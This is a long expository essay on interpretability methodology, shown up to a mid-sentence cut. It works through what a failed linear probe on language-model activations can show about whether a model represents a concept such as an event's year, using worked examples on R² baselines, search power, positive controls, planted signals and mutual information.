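# What failed probes can show about whether a language model represents a concept

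## The step from a failed probe to a missing concept

A language model predicts text by computing a very large number of intermediate values from the text it receives. Probing is a method for finding out what information those values carry. A researcher picks a property of the input, such as the year in which an event took place, and trains a second, much smaller model, called a probe, to predict that property from the intermediate values alone. If the probe predicts well, the values carry information about the property. A bad score supports the conclusion that the language model does not represent the property only if several further assumptions hold. Researchers have drawn conclusions of roughly this kind from failed probes since the mid-2010s.

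### Activations, probes and scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a long list of numbers. In Meta's Llama-2 family, the list has 4,096 numbers in the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to them in two steps. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a second step transforms each token's list separately. The numbers for a given token after a given layer are the activations there, so anyone who wants to probe a model's activations has to choose a layer and a token first.

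Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, did this for dates. They collected names with known dates, among them 37,539 historical figures with their years of death and 28,389 New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020. They ran each name through Llama-2 and saved the activations at its last token, for every layer. Then they fitted linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

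predicted year = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. Training chooses the weights that minimise the sum of the squared errors on the training names and a penalty on large weights. A probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training examples, so we add the penalty to discourage this and judge the probe by its score on names held out of training.

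When the property is a category, such as a word's part of speech, the usual score is accuracy, the share of held-out examples that the probe gets right. For a number such as a year it is R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the mean)

A perfect probe scores 1, a probe no better than guessing the mean scores 0, and a worse one goes below 0. Take four held-out events, with a mean year of 1975, and three invented probes:

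| | True year | Guessing the mean | Close probe | Flat probe | Probe 30 years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suez crisis | 1956 | 1975 | 1960 | 1976 | 1926 |
| First Moon landing | 1969 | 1975 | 1967 | 1973 | 1939 |
| Chernobyl accident | 1986 | 1975 | 1983 | 1974 | 1956 |
| Fall of the Berlin Wall | 1989 | 1975 | 1990 | 1977 | 1959 |
| Sum of squared errors | | 714 | 30 | 704 | 3,600 |
| R² | | 0 | 0.96 | 0.01 | −4.04 |

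The flat probe is an ordinary failure. The last column is more unusual, because that probe puts the events in the right order, with exactly the right gaps between them, and still gets a terrible R². Gurnee and Tegmark found a milder case. When they left a whole type of entertainment work out of the training data, the probe's errors on that type grew, but it still ranked the works well by date. They attributed the errors to a shift in the predictions. A low R² can therefore mean that the activations contain no information about dates, or only that the probe's predicted dates are all off by the same amount.

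Guessing the mean is also a very weak baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the dates in the same datasets from the spelling of the names alone, without a language model, and reached an R² of 0.60 for historical figures, 0.45 for headlines and 0.16 for entertainment. A probe's failure is always relative to some stated baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide whether it failed. For the coordinates of places within New York City, Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probe on the smallest Llama-2 scored 0.22, which beats guessing the mean but falls short of the 0.33 that Garg got from spelling. When a probe fails to beat the spelling baseline, its score gives no evidence that the activations contain more than can be predicted from spelling, but this is much weaker than evidence that they contain no relevant information.

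### How researchers have read low scores

Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that in the method's early years, people commonly took a low score to mean that the property was absent from the representations, or at least not usable. One of the review's two examples is *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* by Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), which Belinkov co-authored. It claimed that if no classifier can learn to predict a property from a sentence's representation, the property is not encoded there, "or rather, not encoded in a useful way". The hedge matters because a representation can contain information that is hard to use.

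The other example is Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), who write in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". They trained small networks to evaluate spelled-out sums with nested brackets, such as five minus ((two minus three) plus seven), and applied this rule to find out which method the best network used. A recursive method would store the value inside the current brackets, which is −1 after the word "three". A cumulative method would store a running total for the whole expression, which is 6 at the same point. Linear probes' predictions of the running total had a correlation of 0.95 with the true values, over 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each. For the bracket values, the correlation was 0.52. Hupkes and colleagues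 concluded that the network was unlikely to be using a fully recursive method.

That is a fairly careful use of a low score, because the same kind of probe succeeded on the same network with the rival hypothesis, which shows that the method could find something. But a correlation of 0.52 is still above zero, and a linear probe cannot show whether the network stores the bracket values nonlinearly. Hupkes and colleagues deliberately chose a linear probe because they wanted it to read out a value rather than compute it, but this choice makes a failure harder to interpret.

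Belinkov's own criticisms of probing mostly concern high scores, which a probe may reach by memorising or by picking up a property that the model never uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found that probes could recover a property well above chance even when it was pure noise with respect to the model's task. They also report a side result about low scores. When they trained versions of a sentence-processing network with between 10 and 600 hidden units, the smaller versions did the task about as well as the larger ones, but probes on them scored worse. A probe's accuracy can therefore drop without any drop in what the network can do, though these experiments included properties that the task did not need, and the result might be different for a property that the task did need.

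Current advice is stricter. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of research on the inner workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that a low score can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough. Their table of appropriate and inappropriate uses of probing lists inferring "not encoded" from low accuracy as inappropriate. However, their six methodological standards focus more on avoiding false positives. They include comparing the probe with one trained on random labels, using the simplest adequate probe, and checking that findings hold across data splits. None of the six requires showing that the probe can find a property known to be present. Preferring simple probes is a sensible guard against probes that learn the property themselves instead of reading it from the model, but it also makes a search more likely to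 miss information that is present.

### The argument premise by premise

Written out in full, the inference from a failed probe to a missing concept has five premises.

1. The probe did not find the concept.
2. If the concept were decodable from the activations, the probe would have found it.
3. If the activations encoded the concept, it would be decodable.
4. If the model represented the concept, its activations would encode it.
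5. If the model had the concept, it would represent it.

Therefore the model lacks the concept.

A property is decodable if some probe from a stated family, such as all linear probes, can recover it from the model's activations to a stated accuracy. The activations encode the property if they carry any statistical information about it, whether or not anything can read that information. The model represents the property if its activations encode it and later computation uses that information in a way that lets the activations stand for the property. Philosophers and researchers disagree about what else representation requires.

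The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. But it relies on four conditional premises. Someone who is 90 percent confident in each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 66 percent confident that all four are true.

Premise 2 is false when the search was too weak because it used too few training examples, a badly set penalty, the wrong layer or the wrong token. Gurnee and Tegmark trained both linear probes and nonlinear ones, which were small neural networks with 256 hidden units. Two such units are enough to copy any linear probe exactly, so the best nonlinear probe fits at least as well as the best linear one. But on headlines, with the smallest Llama-2, the nonlinear probe scored 0.47 and the linear one 0.56. Both probes used the same activations, so the nonlinear probe's lower score must come from how it learned from its examples.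 The choice of token also mattered, since the score for headlines rose when Gurnee and Tegmark read the activations at a full stop added after the headline instead of at its last word.

Premise 3 is false when the model contains the information in a form that no probe in the chosen family can detect, as when a year depends on how two activations interact and the probe can only add them. How often this happens in language models is an open question. A linear probe could detect concepts that are stored as directions. Barez and colleagues regard the idea that models store concepts this way as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they cite several counterexamples.

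Premise 4 is true by definition if "represented" means encoded and used. It is false if a model can also represent something in its weights, the numbers fixed by training, without any trace of it in the activations for the given text. For example, a model might store the date of the Suez crisis but retrieve it only when a prompt requires it, so a year probe could conceivably fail when the model is given only the event's name. In Gurnee and Tegmark's experiments, however, asking explicitly for the date or location made little or no difference to the scores.

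Premise 5 is false if a model can have a concept without any single state that represents it. For example, a model's competence with dates might consist of many separate mechanisms, one for wars, another for album releases, and another for verb tenses, which together produce all the behavior we would expect from a model that has the concept. Whether a model with only these mechanisms counts as having the concept is a philosophical question that probe scores can't settle.

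### Five conclusions of different reach

People who write that "the probe failed" may be drawing any of several conclusions. Suppose we train a linear probe to predict each event's year from the layer 20 activation at the last token of the event's name, and it scores an R² of 0.01.

The weakest conclusion is that this probe failed in one training run on one dataset. It requires only premise 1.

A larger claim is that no linear probe can recover the year from these activations. This claim requires premise 2, and it still covers only layer 20 and the last token. Gurnee and Tegmark trained a probe for every layer and found that the scores climb through the first half of the model before levelling off, so probing only the earliest layers would have produced much lower scores for the same model.

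Premise 3 then leads to the claim that the activations do not encode the year. That claim covers every possible way of reading the activations, including ways nobody has thought of, so a finite number of failed probes can make it more or less probable but cannot establish it.

Premise 4 then gives the claim that the model does not represent the year, and premise 5 the claim that it lacks the concept.

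Each of these conclusions is further from the evidence than the last because it needs one more premise. They are not strictly ordered by logical strength, since "not represented" can be true when "not encoded" is false. For example, if the activations encode a year that the model never uses, the year is encoded but not represented. A researcher may be able to support "not represented" without showing "not encoded", by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes. But a failed probe can support "not represented" only by first supporting "not encoded", which is the hardest of these claims to establish.

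### A year is not the concept of time

A probe tests whether a model's activations track a variable, a quantity with a known value for every example. Premise 1 leaves out the difference between such a variable and a concept. Belinkov lists among the method's limits that the researcher has to define the property in advance and usually has to find a dataset with labels for it. For time, the convenient label is the year. But having a concept of time seems to involve much more, such as telling before from after, judging how long things last, and reasoning about what has not happened yet. Even "the year" covers more than one variable. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) deals with the year that a model treats as the present, which is different from the year of a past event such as the Suez crisis.

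Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe can succeed even if the model doesn't represent the variable being probed. If a model only had a yes-or-no feature for each country, a probe could weight each feature by that country's latitude and add them up, producing a decent map that existed only in the probe. A probe could construct dates from features for decades in the same way. A probe can also fail because the model doesn't know the facts, just as a person who understands dates can't date the Suez crisis without having heard of it. Gurnee and Tegmark had expected their poor scores for New York City because most of the places in that dataset are obscure, and they did not conclude that Llama-2 has no notion of location.

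Some of the disagreement about premise 5 is probably about what "concept" means. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts. By that definition, a well-behaved year variable inside a model could itself count as a concept, and the step from having it to representing it would be almost trivial. If having a concept is instead a broad ability to apply a notion, combine it with others and reason with it, then the year variable is at most one component of a concept of time. A model could lack that component, or have it in a form nobody has probed for, and still have much of the ability.

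## When failing to find something is evidence that it is absent

Premise 2 was that the probe would have found the concept if the concept were decodable from the activations. If this means the probe was certain to find it, the premise is almost always false, since any search can miss something. The premise is more useful if we replace "would have found it" with a probability. The power of a search is the probability that it finds a property that is there, and a failed search is strong evidence of absence only if its power was high.

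### How far a failure lowers the probability

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Besides the power, we need two other numbers. One is the prior, p, which is the probability we gave to the property's presence before the search. The other is the false-positive rate, f, which is the probability that the search reports the property when it is absent, perhaps because a lucky choice of test examples lifted the probe above its baseline. After a failure, the probability that the property is present is

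p × (1 − power) / [p × (1 − power) + (1 − p) × (1 − f)]

Suppose we think a layer's activations are as likely as not to contain the year, so p is 0.5, and f is 0.1. If the power is 0.8, the probe fails 20 percent of the time when the year is there and 90 percent of the time when it isn't. A failure then lowers the probability that the year is there to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45), or 0.18. If the power is only 0.3, a failure lowers it to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.45), or 0.44, which is hardly a change from 0.5.

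| Power of the search | Probability of presence after a failure, starting from 0.5 | Starting from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

In the top row, the power equals the false-positive rate, so the probe fails equally often either way, and a failure doesn't change the probability that the property is present. With any higher power, a failure is more likely if the property is absent than if it is present, so it lowers that probability at least slightly.

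The right-hand column matters because a high prior is often justified. If a model answers nearly every question about dates correctly, its activations very probably contain dates at some point while it answers. Someone who starts with a prior of 0.9 should still think presence twice as likely as absence after a probe with a power of 0.8 fails.

In a weak search, a success is also stronger evidence than a failure. With a prior of 0.5 and a power of 0.3, a success would raise the probability to 0.75, four times as far as a failure would lower it. The two effects balance on average because such a search fails 80 percent of the time. Anyone who runs many weak searches should therefore expect many failures, each of which is only weak evidence of absence.

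### Ten failures of the same kind

Repeated failures can be counted as separate pieces of evidence only if the tests are independent. Suppose a researcher trains ten linear probes, each with a power of 0.45 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, on different samples of events, and all ten fail. If the ten tests were independent, applying Bayes' rule ten times would lower the probability that the model represents the concept from 0.5 to less than 0.01.

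But probes of one kind tend to fail for the same reason. Suppose that the power of 0.45 comes about as follows. If the year is present, there is an even chance that the model stores it linearly, in which case each linear probe finds it 80 percent of the time. Otherwise the model stores it in some nonlinear form, and a linear probe does no better than it would if the year were absent. The average of 0.8 and 0.1 is 0.45, so a single probe has the same power as before. The effect of ten failures is completely different:

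| | Before | After one failed linear probe | After ten | After a failed nonlinear probe as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year absent | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Present, stored linearly | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Present, stored nonlinearly | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

Absence starts out twice as likely as nonlinear storage and is still twice as likely after ten failures, or after a thousand, because linear probes fail equally often in both cases. The probability of presence can't fall below 0.33. The last column adds one failure of a nonlinear probe that would find the year 80 percent of the time in either form, and this single result does more than the last nine linear ones put together. (Whether a nonlinear probe really has that much power is a separate question. On headlines, Gurnee and Tegmark's nonlinear probe did worse than their linear one.)

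The same reasoning applies to a wrong choice of layer, token or dataset. Repeating a search rules out bad luck, but a mistake shared by every repetition is as likely to be the explanation after ten failures as after two.

### Whether anyone can agree on the power

Philosophers of science have argued about the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Taken literally, it conflicts with probability theory. If finding something would raise the probability of a hypothesis, failing to find it must lower that probability, at least a little. The philosopher Elliott Sober concluded that we should read the slogan charitably, to mean that absence of evidence is usually very weak evidence of absence.

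In *Objective Evidence and Absence*, Strevens (2008) replies to Sober that a failed search is evidence, but usually not objective evidence, because scientists have no agreed way to determine how strong it is. His example, taken from Sober, is an expedition that looks for the fossil of a form intermediate between two species. Finding one more or less settles the matter, however likely or unlikely the find was, because the fossil could not exist unless the animal had. If the expedition finds nothing, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely it was to find a fossil of an animal that did exist. That depends on where the animal lived, what ate it and how its remains might have been preserved, and scientists will disagree about all of these. They can agree that the failure counts against the animal's existence and still have no way to decide whether the animal never existed or the expedition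 hadn't looked nearly hard enough.

Probing has the same problem. Suppose two researchers agree on every number in the last example except the chance that a model which contains the year stores it linearly. One puts that chance at 90 percent and the other at 50 percent. After ten failed linear probes, the first should put the probability that the model contains the year at 9 percent and the second at 33 percent, and the ten results cannot settle their disagreement.

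Strevens points out that this way of thinking leads to a rather extreme doctrine, that a fruitless search is scientific evidence of absence only if it has covered every possible place. He presents this as an interpretation of what statisticians mean by the slogan, and doesn't defend it. I think the doctrine is too pessimistic for language models. A researcher can put a known signal into a model's activations and count how often the search finds it, whereas a palaeontologist can't run a comparable test on the fossil record. A successful probe is less conclusive than a fossil, though, because probes sometimes succeed when the model doesn't have the property in question.

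*When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, by Brewer, objects to the probabilistic account by citing the practice of palaeogeologists, who appeal to missing evidence even when they had no strong expectation of finding any. Brewer argues that such appeals are warranted because they give researchers a framework for investigating the auxiliary hypotheses, the further assumptions that connect a hypothesis to the evidence. This seems right about how a weak failure can be useful. A failed linear probe can be a good reason to check whether the model stores dates nonlinearly, but it should still raise the probability of absence only as far as the probe's power allows.

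### Are failures more informative than successes?

Researchers disagree about whether a probe's failure to find something is evidence that it is absent. Marro (2025), in *Probing for Compositionality in LLMs*, an abstract for the LIFT conference, argues that negative results "appear more informative" than positive ones. He reasons that a successful probe may have picked up something the model encodes only incidentally, whereas finding no trace of a computation strongly indicates that the model did not perform it.

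Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) take nearly the opposite view in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works on the inner structure of neural networks. They write that a probe's failure to learn a property is "not necessarily an indicator that it is not represented". They give the example of an underparameterized probe, which has too few adjustable weights to express the relationship it is meant to learn.

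A successful search multiplies the odds that the concept is present by power / f, where f is the false-positive rate, and a failed search divides them by (1 − f) / (1 − power). For any search that does better than chance, failure is therefore the stronger evidence exactly when a miss is less likely than a false positive. With a false-positive rate of 0.1, this requires a power above 0.9.

Marro's worry about successes is that f is high, if we count a success as a false positive whenever the model never performed the computation. Suppose f is 0.4 and the power is 0.8. If the probability starts at 0.5, a success raises it only to 0.67 while a failure lowers it to 0.25, so the failure is more informative. But if f were 0.1, the same failure would lower the probability to 0.18. Raising f therefore weakens the evidence from a failure too, and the failure is more informative only because the evidence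 from a success weakens even more. A failure can be strong evidence only if the power is high, and Marro's argument gives no reason to think it is.

Marro is right when the search is for a specific computation with a known trace and the probe would very probably detect that trace. Hupkes and colleagues' comparison of two ways of evaluating nested sums comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, because their probes did find the rival computation. Räuker and colleagues are right whenever the probe has little chance of finding the property in the form the model uses. If a linear probe is no more likely to detect a nonlinear form than to give a false alarm, its failure is no evidence against that form.

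Marro's own material shows how hard it is to tell which case we are in. He reviewed 21 probing studies that bear on whether language models build the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts. He grouped their results by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Probes scored above 90 on tasks such as labelling entities and finding who did what to whom, and below 60 on some tasks about negation, logical inference and the large-scale structure of a dialogue. Scores fell gradually as the properties became more abstract.

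Models may lack the abstract properties, or the searches for them may have been weaker. Marro notes that researchers have done far more studies on the less abstract levels. He calls the evidence for representations of whole propositions or discourse "inconclusive at best", and allows that models may produce the same behavior in a way that the theory behind the probes does not predict. This is much more cautious than his general remark about negative results, and I think it is the better conclusion.

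### How to measure the power of a search

The most basic part of power is whether the test set is large enough. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) estimates the power of comparisons between two probes, or two versions of one probe, using McNemar's test, which is based only on the examples that one gets right and the other gets wrong. To estimate power, a researcher repeatedly draws samples from the test data, runs McNemar's test on each, and counts how often the difference is statistically significant. The usual target is a power of at least 0.8.

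Take an invented case with 400 test examples. The probe is right and the baseline wrong on 30 of them, and the reverse holds for 20, so the probe is 2.5 percentage points more accurate. McNemar's statistic is

(30 − 20)² / (30 + 20) = 2

which is below the threshold of 3.84 for significance at the usual 5 percent level. A researcher might report that the probe did no better than the baseline. But if the 2.5-point advantage is real, a test set of this size would detect it only about 30 percent of the time, and it would take about 1,600 examples to reach a power of 0.8.

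This calculation covers only bad luck in the choice of test examples. A probe on the wrong layer could still find nothing with a million test examples. To learn the power of the whole search, we have to run it on a concept that we know the model represents.

#### Positive controls

A positive control is a property we know is present and search for with the same method. If the method can't find the control either, its failure to find the year is not good evidence that the year is absent. The control has to be about as hard to find as the target. Whether a token begins with a capital letter would be a poor control for the year, because even a very weak probe might find it. A better control would be another continuous quantity that the model can demonstrably report for the same names, with a similar number of examples and similar label noise.

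A case from neuroscience shows that even a well-matched control can mislead. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue, each containing a great many neurons. Researchers train classifiers on the pattern across blocks, much as one trains a probe on activations. Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015), in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI*, applied this kind of analysis to both fMRI data and recordings from individual neurons in macaques. The recordings came from a well-studied set of brain regions that respond to faces. The monkeys saw images of five different men, according to Discover's *Single Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*.

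The fMRI classifiers could readily identify which way a face was turned but not whose face it was, although the neurons in those regions carried that information. In the passage that Discover quotes, Dubois and colleagues explain that decoding success depends strongly on how the neurons encoding a variable are arranged in the brain. For instance, if neurons that respond more to one man's face are thoroughly mixed with neurons that respond more to another's, a block's total activity can be the same for both men.

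The direction of the face would have made an excellent positive control for its identity. Both tests used the same images, brain regions and kind of classifier, and the test for direction succeeded. Anyone who took that success as proof that the method worked would have wrongly concluded that these regions do not distinguish one man from another. The success could show only that the method finds variables arranged in the same way as face direction.

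Language models are easier to study than brains in one respect, because we can read every activation exactly instead of averaging over blocks of tissue. Averaging activations over all the tokens in a sentence before training the probe loses some of this detail. But whether a probe finds a property still depends on how the property is stored. A successful linear probe for one property shows that the search can find linearly stored properties, but the property we are looking for may not be stored linearly.

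#### Planted signals

With a planted signal, the researcher controls the format as well. Take the saved activations, shuffle the years so that they no longer match the events, and then add the shuffled years back in by hand:

new activations = old activations + s × (standardised year) × v

Here v is a fixed direction chosen at random, and s sets the strength of the signal. The researcher then runs the entire search, including the choice of layer and penalty, without using any knowledge of the added signal. Repeating this with many random directions gives the search's power at that signal strength, which is the share of runs that find the signal. The false-positive rate is the share of runs that report a signal when none was added.

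If the old activations vary along v with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the shuffled years, then reading that direction alone gives an R² of s² / (s² + 1), where s is the signal's strength. A strength of 0.5 therefore gives an R² of 0.2. A researcher can report that the search would have found a signal this strong in, say, 95 percent of cases, which is more informative than reporting only that the search failed.

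The result holds only for the format that the researcher planted. Researchers can also plant nonlinear signals, for example by making the year depend on whether two activations have the same sign, but they can't plant every format a model might have learned. Tests with planted signals can settle part of the disagreement that Strevens describes, but the rest remains a disagreement about which formats are plausible.

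#### Learning curves, intervals and equivalence tests

A learning curve shows how a probe's score on held-out data changes with the number of training examples. If the score is still climbing when the examples run out, the failure is probably due more to the size of the dataset than to the model. A curve that stays flat at the baseline is better evidence that the concept is absent. It isn't conclusive, because a linear probe on 4,096 activations with only a few hundred examples may stay near zero for a long stretch before it starts to improve.

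A confidence interval gives the range of advantages over the baseline that are consistent with the data. If a probe's R² is 0.01 above the baseline, an interval from −0.02 to 0.04 for the difference rules out all but a small advantage. An interval from −0.20 to 0.22 around the same 0.01 rules out very little, yet a paper might report either result as "no significant difference".

An equivalence test turns this into a formal decision. An ordinary test assumes there is no difference unless the data show otherwise, so a small, noisy study will nearly always appear to show no difference. An equivalence test instead assumes that the difference is at least as large as some margin, such as 0.05, and the researcher can claim a negative result only by rejecting that assumption. In the example above, the narrow interval would pass and the wide one would fail. The researcher has to choose the margin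 in advance and justify it, since a model might make good use of a signal that accounts for only a small part of the variation in its activations.

These three tools make us much more confident that a particular kind of probe failed, but they can't show that it was the right kind of probe.

### When the data leave nothing to find

So far the causes of failure have been in the probe or in the way the model stores the property. The data can also be at fault. Garg proposes to read every score against two reference points. The floor is the R² that some stated set of simple inputs can already achieve, like the spelling baseline for dates. The ceiling is the best R² that anything could achieve from the model's full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the useful quantity is the share of it that the probe recovers:

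U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg's paper is a single-author preprint from October 2026 and is not known to have been peer reviewed. Its main experiment is worth following in detail because it has exact values for both reference points.

Garg trained small transformers to do meta-analysis, the statistical method for combining several studies of the same effect. Each study reports an estimate and the variance due to its limited sample. The true effects also differ from study to study, with a variance τ² that the transformer never sees. The best way to combine the studies is to weight each one by

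1 / (sampling variance + τ²)

A transformer that does the task well therefore has to infer τ² from how widely the estimates scatter. The probe's target was the logarithm of the sum of these weights. The floor was how well the sampling variances alone could predict this target, and the ceiling was how well the variances and the estimates together could predict it.

Garg then tested the trained models on a different kind of data, in which most of the scatter came from sampling. For the largest model, the results were:

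| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Probe's R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered (U) | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The raw score fell by more than a third because the shifted data contained less information about the target. Even a perfect reader of the input could reach only 0.47 on that data, and the probe recovered (0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09), or 82 percent, of the available range. Someone who saw only the drop in the score and the models' prediction errors, which grew by a factor of 12 to 15, would probably conclude that the representation had broken down.

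Subtracting a baseline would not have been enough to show this. Garg also measured how much the activations add to a linear probe that already has the sampling variances, and this gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31. Dividing the gain by the headroom, which had shrunk in the same proportion, removes the apparent loss.

The experiment doesn't show why the models did so much worse than an ideal estimator on the shifted data. On the original data, their errors were within 3 percent of those of an ideal estimator given τ², but on the shifted data they were 2.1 to 2.6 times as large. Part of this gap might come from the lost information, since the models have to infer τ². But the models may also have become worse at using what they had inferred, and a steady U wouldn't rule that out. Task performance and probe scores don't always agree, so a bad output doesn't prove that a representation is missing, and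 neither does a low probe score.

#### Two ways for headroom to vanish

If the floor and the ceiling are equal, a model that has inferred the hidden quantity and a model that hasn't can get the same score. The power of the search is then no higher than its false-positive rate, as in the top row of the first table, and a failed search is no evidence either way about whether the model has inferred the quantity. Garg shows that this can happen in two ways.

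In one case, which Garg calls weak target sensitivity, the target hardly depends on the hidden quantity. In the meta-analysis task, τ² lies between 0 and 0.5. For a study with a sampling variance of 0.1, the correct weight falls from 10 to about 1.7 as τ² increases over that range. For a study with a sampling variance of 10, it falls only from 0.100 to 0.095, so a model could ignore τ² entirely and still get almost exactly the right weight.

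The other cause is weak identification, where the target may depend strongly on the hidden quantity but the input doesn't reveal it. In this case, the ceiling falls to the level of the floor. For example, if sampling noise accounts for nearly all the scatter between studies, nobody can tell from the scatter how much the true effects differ. The table shows that Garg's shift in the data lowered the ceiling by 0.35 and raised the floor by 0.08, so weak identification had the much larger effect. In a separate simulation of gene activity in single cells, Garg varied the two causes independently and found that the headroom stayed large only when the target depended on the hidden quantity and the data revealed it.

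For language models, we usually can't compute the ceiling. Garg sets it to 1 for the published probes re-examined in the preprint, and notes that this can only make U too low. That error is safe for someone trying to show that a model represents a concept, but it can make a represented concept look absent. For example, the name of an obscure battle determines its date, so a ceiling of 1 is correct in principle, but a model that has never come across the battle can't reach it.

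The floor is easier to estimate, and it can be very high. In 2024, Chen and colleagues published probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies between 0.94 and 0.98. Garg trained a classifier on short sequences of characters and words from the same conversations, which were role-play written to reveal these attributes. The classifier reached 0.92 to 0.98, and the probes' scores all lay within its margin of error. Garg concludes that the probes' scores can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents these attributes. Lower scores would have been just as hard to interpret.

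Sometimes a different test gives probes more room to outperform a text classifier. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models represent whether a statement is true. On statements about which of two numbers is larger, Garg's text classifier was already right 97 to 99 percent of the time, so a probe could add almost nothing. But when Garg trained the classifier on those statements and tested it on statements about Spanish–English translations, it scored 0.49, about chance, while the published probes reached 0.97. If the probes had failed that test, the failure would have been real evidence against a representation of truth that works across subjects, because they could have outscored the classifier by nearly the full range between chance and a perfect score.

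## What it means for activations to encode a concept

Premise 3 was that if the activations encoded the concept, the concept would be decodable. But encoding a concept requires only that the activations carry some statistical information about it. This condition is so weak that almost any network, even an untrained one, meets it for almost any property of its input. Being decodable by a particular kind of probe is a much stronger condition, so premise 3 is often false.

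### Mutual information

The standard measure of statistical information is mutual information, which comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. It is based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If an event is equally likely to belong to any of eight decades, the uncertainty about its decade is three bits, because three yes-or-no questions can settle it. Now suppose the activations narrow the choice to two equally likely decades. One bit of uncertainty remains, so the activations carry two bits of information about the decade. In general,

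I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here T is the property and R is the activations. H(T) is the uncertainty about T before seeing R, and H(T | R) is the average uncertainty left for an observer who knows R and uses it optimally. This observer has unlimited computing power and already knows exactly how R relates to T, whereas a probe has to learn that relationship from a limited number of examples.

The data-processing inequality is a theorem about this quantity. For any function c,

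I(T; c(R)) ≤ I(T; R)

No calculation on R can increase its information about T. For example, rounding years to decades loses the exact year, and no later calculation on the decades can recover it.

### Why activations encode nearly everything the text determines

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used this theorem to argue that if probing is meant to measure mutual information, the answer is known before anyone trains a probe. A model computes its activations from the text, so they can't carry more information about a property than the text does. If no two texts ever produce the same activations, it is also possible in principle to work back from the activations to the text, so they can't carry less. The two amounts are therefore equal:

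I(T; activations) = I(T; text)

The second step assumes that different texts always give different activations. Pimentel and colleagues defend this by arguing that there are countably many sentences but uncountably many lists of real numbers, so two sentences have essentially no chance of giving exactly the same activations. They were writing about syntax in BERT, an early transformer, but the argument doesn't depend on BERT or syntax.

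Even an untrained transformer with random weights encodes, in Shannon's sense, the year of every event whose name identifies it. The names "Suez crisis" and "Fall of the Berlin Wall" produce different activations, so someone with a large enough look-up table could read 1956 from the first set and 1989 from the second. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish a model that has learned when the Suez crisis happened from one that has learned nothing.

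Activations can still fail to encode a property in two kinds of case. In the first, the text contains no information about the property, as when the property is the result of a coin toss made after the text was written. In the second, the researcher has chosen a token that comes too early. In most current language models, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they can't contain information about later text beyond what the earlier text suggests. Outside these cases, the prior probability that the activations encode the property is close to 1, and a failed probe can lower it only slightly.

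A probe's score can't establish how much information is missing either. If a probe assigns probabilities to the possible values of T, its average error in bits (the cross-entropy) is at least as large as the true remaining uncertainty, so

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy of the probe

A probe's performance therefore gives a lower bound on how much information the activations carry about the concept. When a probe fails, that bound is zero bits, which adds nothing because information can't be negative. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the best probe for estimating this information is always the most accurate one available, however complex, because it gives the highest lower bound.

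Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues include a false negative that we can detect from theory. They trained probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, using either BERT's activations or fastText, a method that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In Turkish, the uncertainty about the part of speech was 3.03 bits. The fastText probe reduced it to 0.23 bits, and the BERT probe only to 0.36. BERT's activations identify the word, so they must carry at least as much information as the word's fixed vector. The BERT probe therefore missed at least 0.13 bits, setting aside sampling error in the test data, even though it was the best of 50 neural networks with different settings. The BERT probe did not beat the fastText probe in six of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute these results to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set.

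### Whether transformers really preserve their input

A counting argument about random vectors is suggestive, but a transformer's activations aren't random draws. Its parts also discard information when we consider them separately. For example, normalization rescales activations, so two lists that differ only in scale can come out the same. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, nevertheless prove that a whole language model almost surely gives different activations for different prompts. A function with this property is called injective. Their theorem has several conditions:

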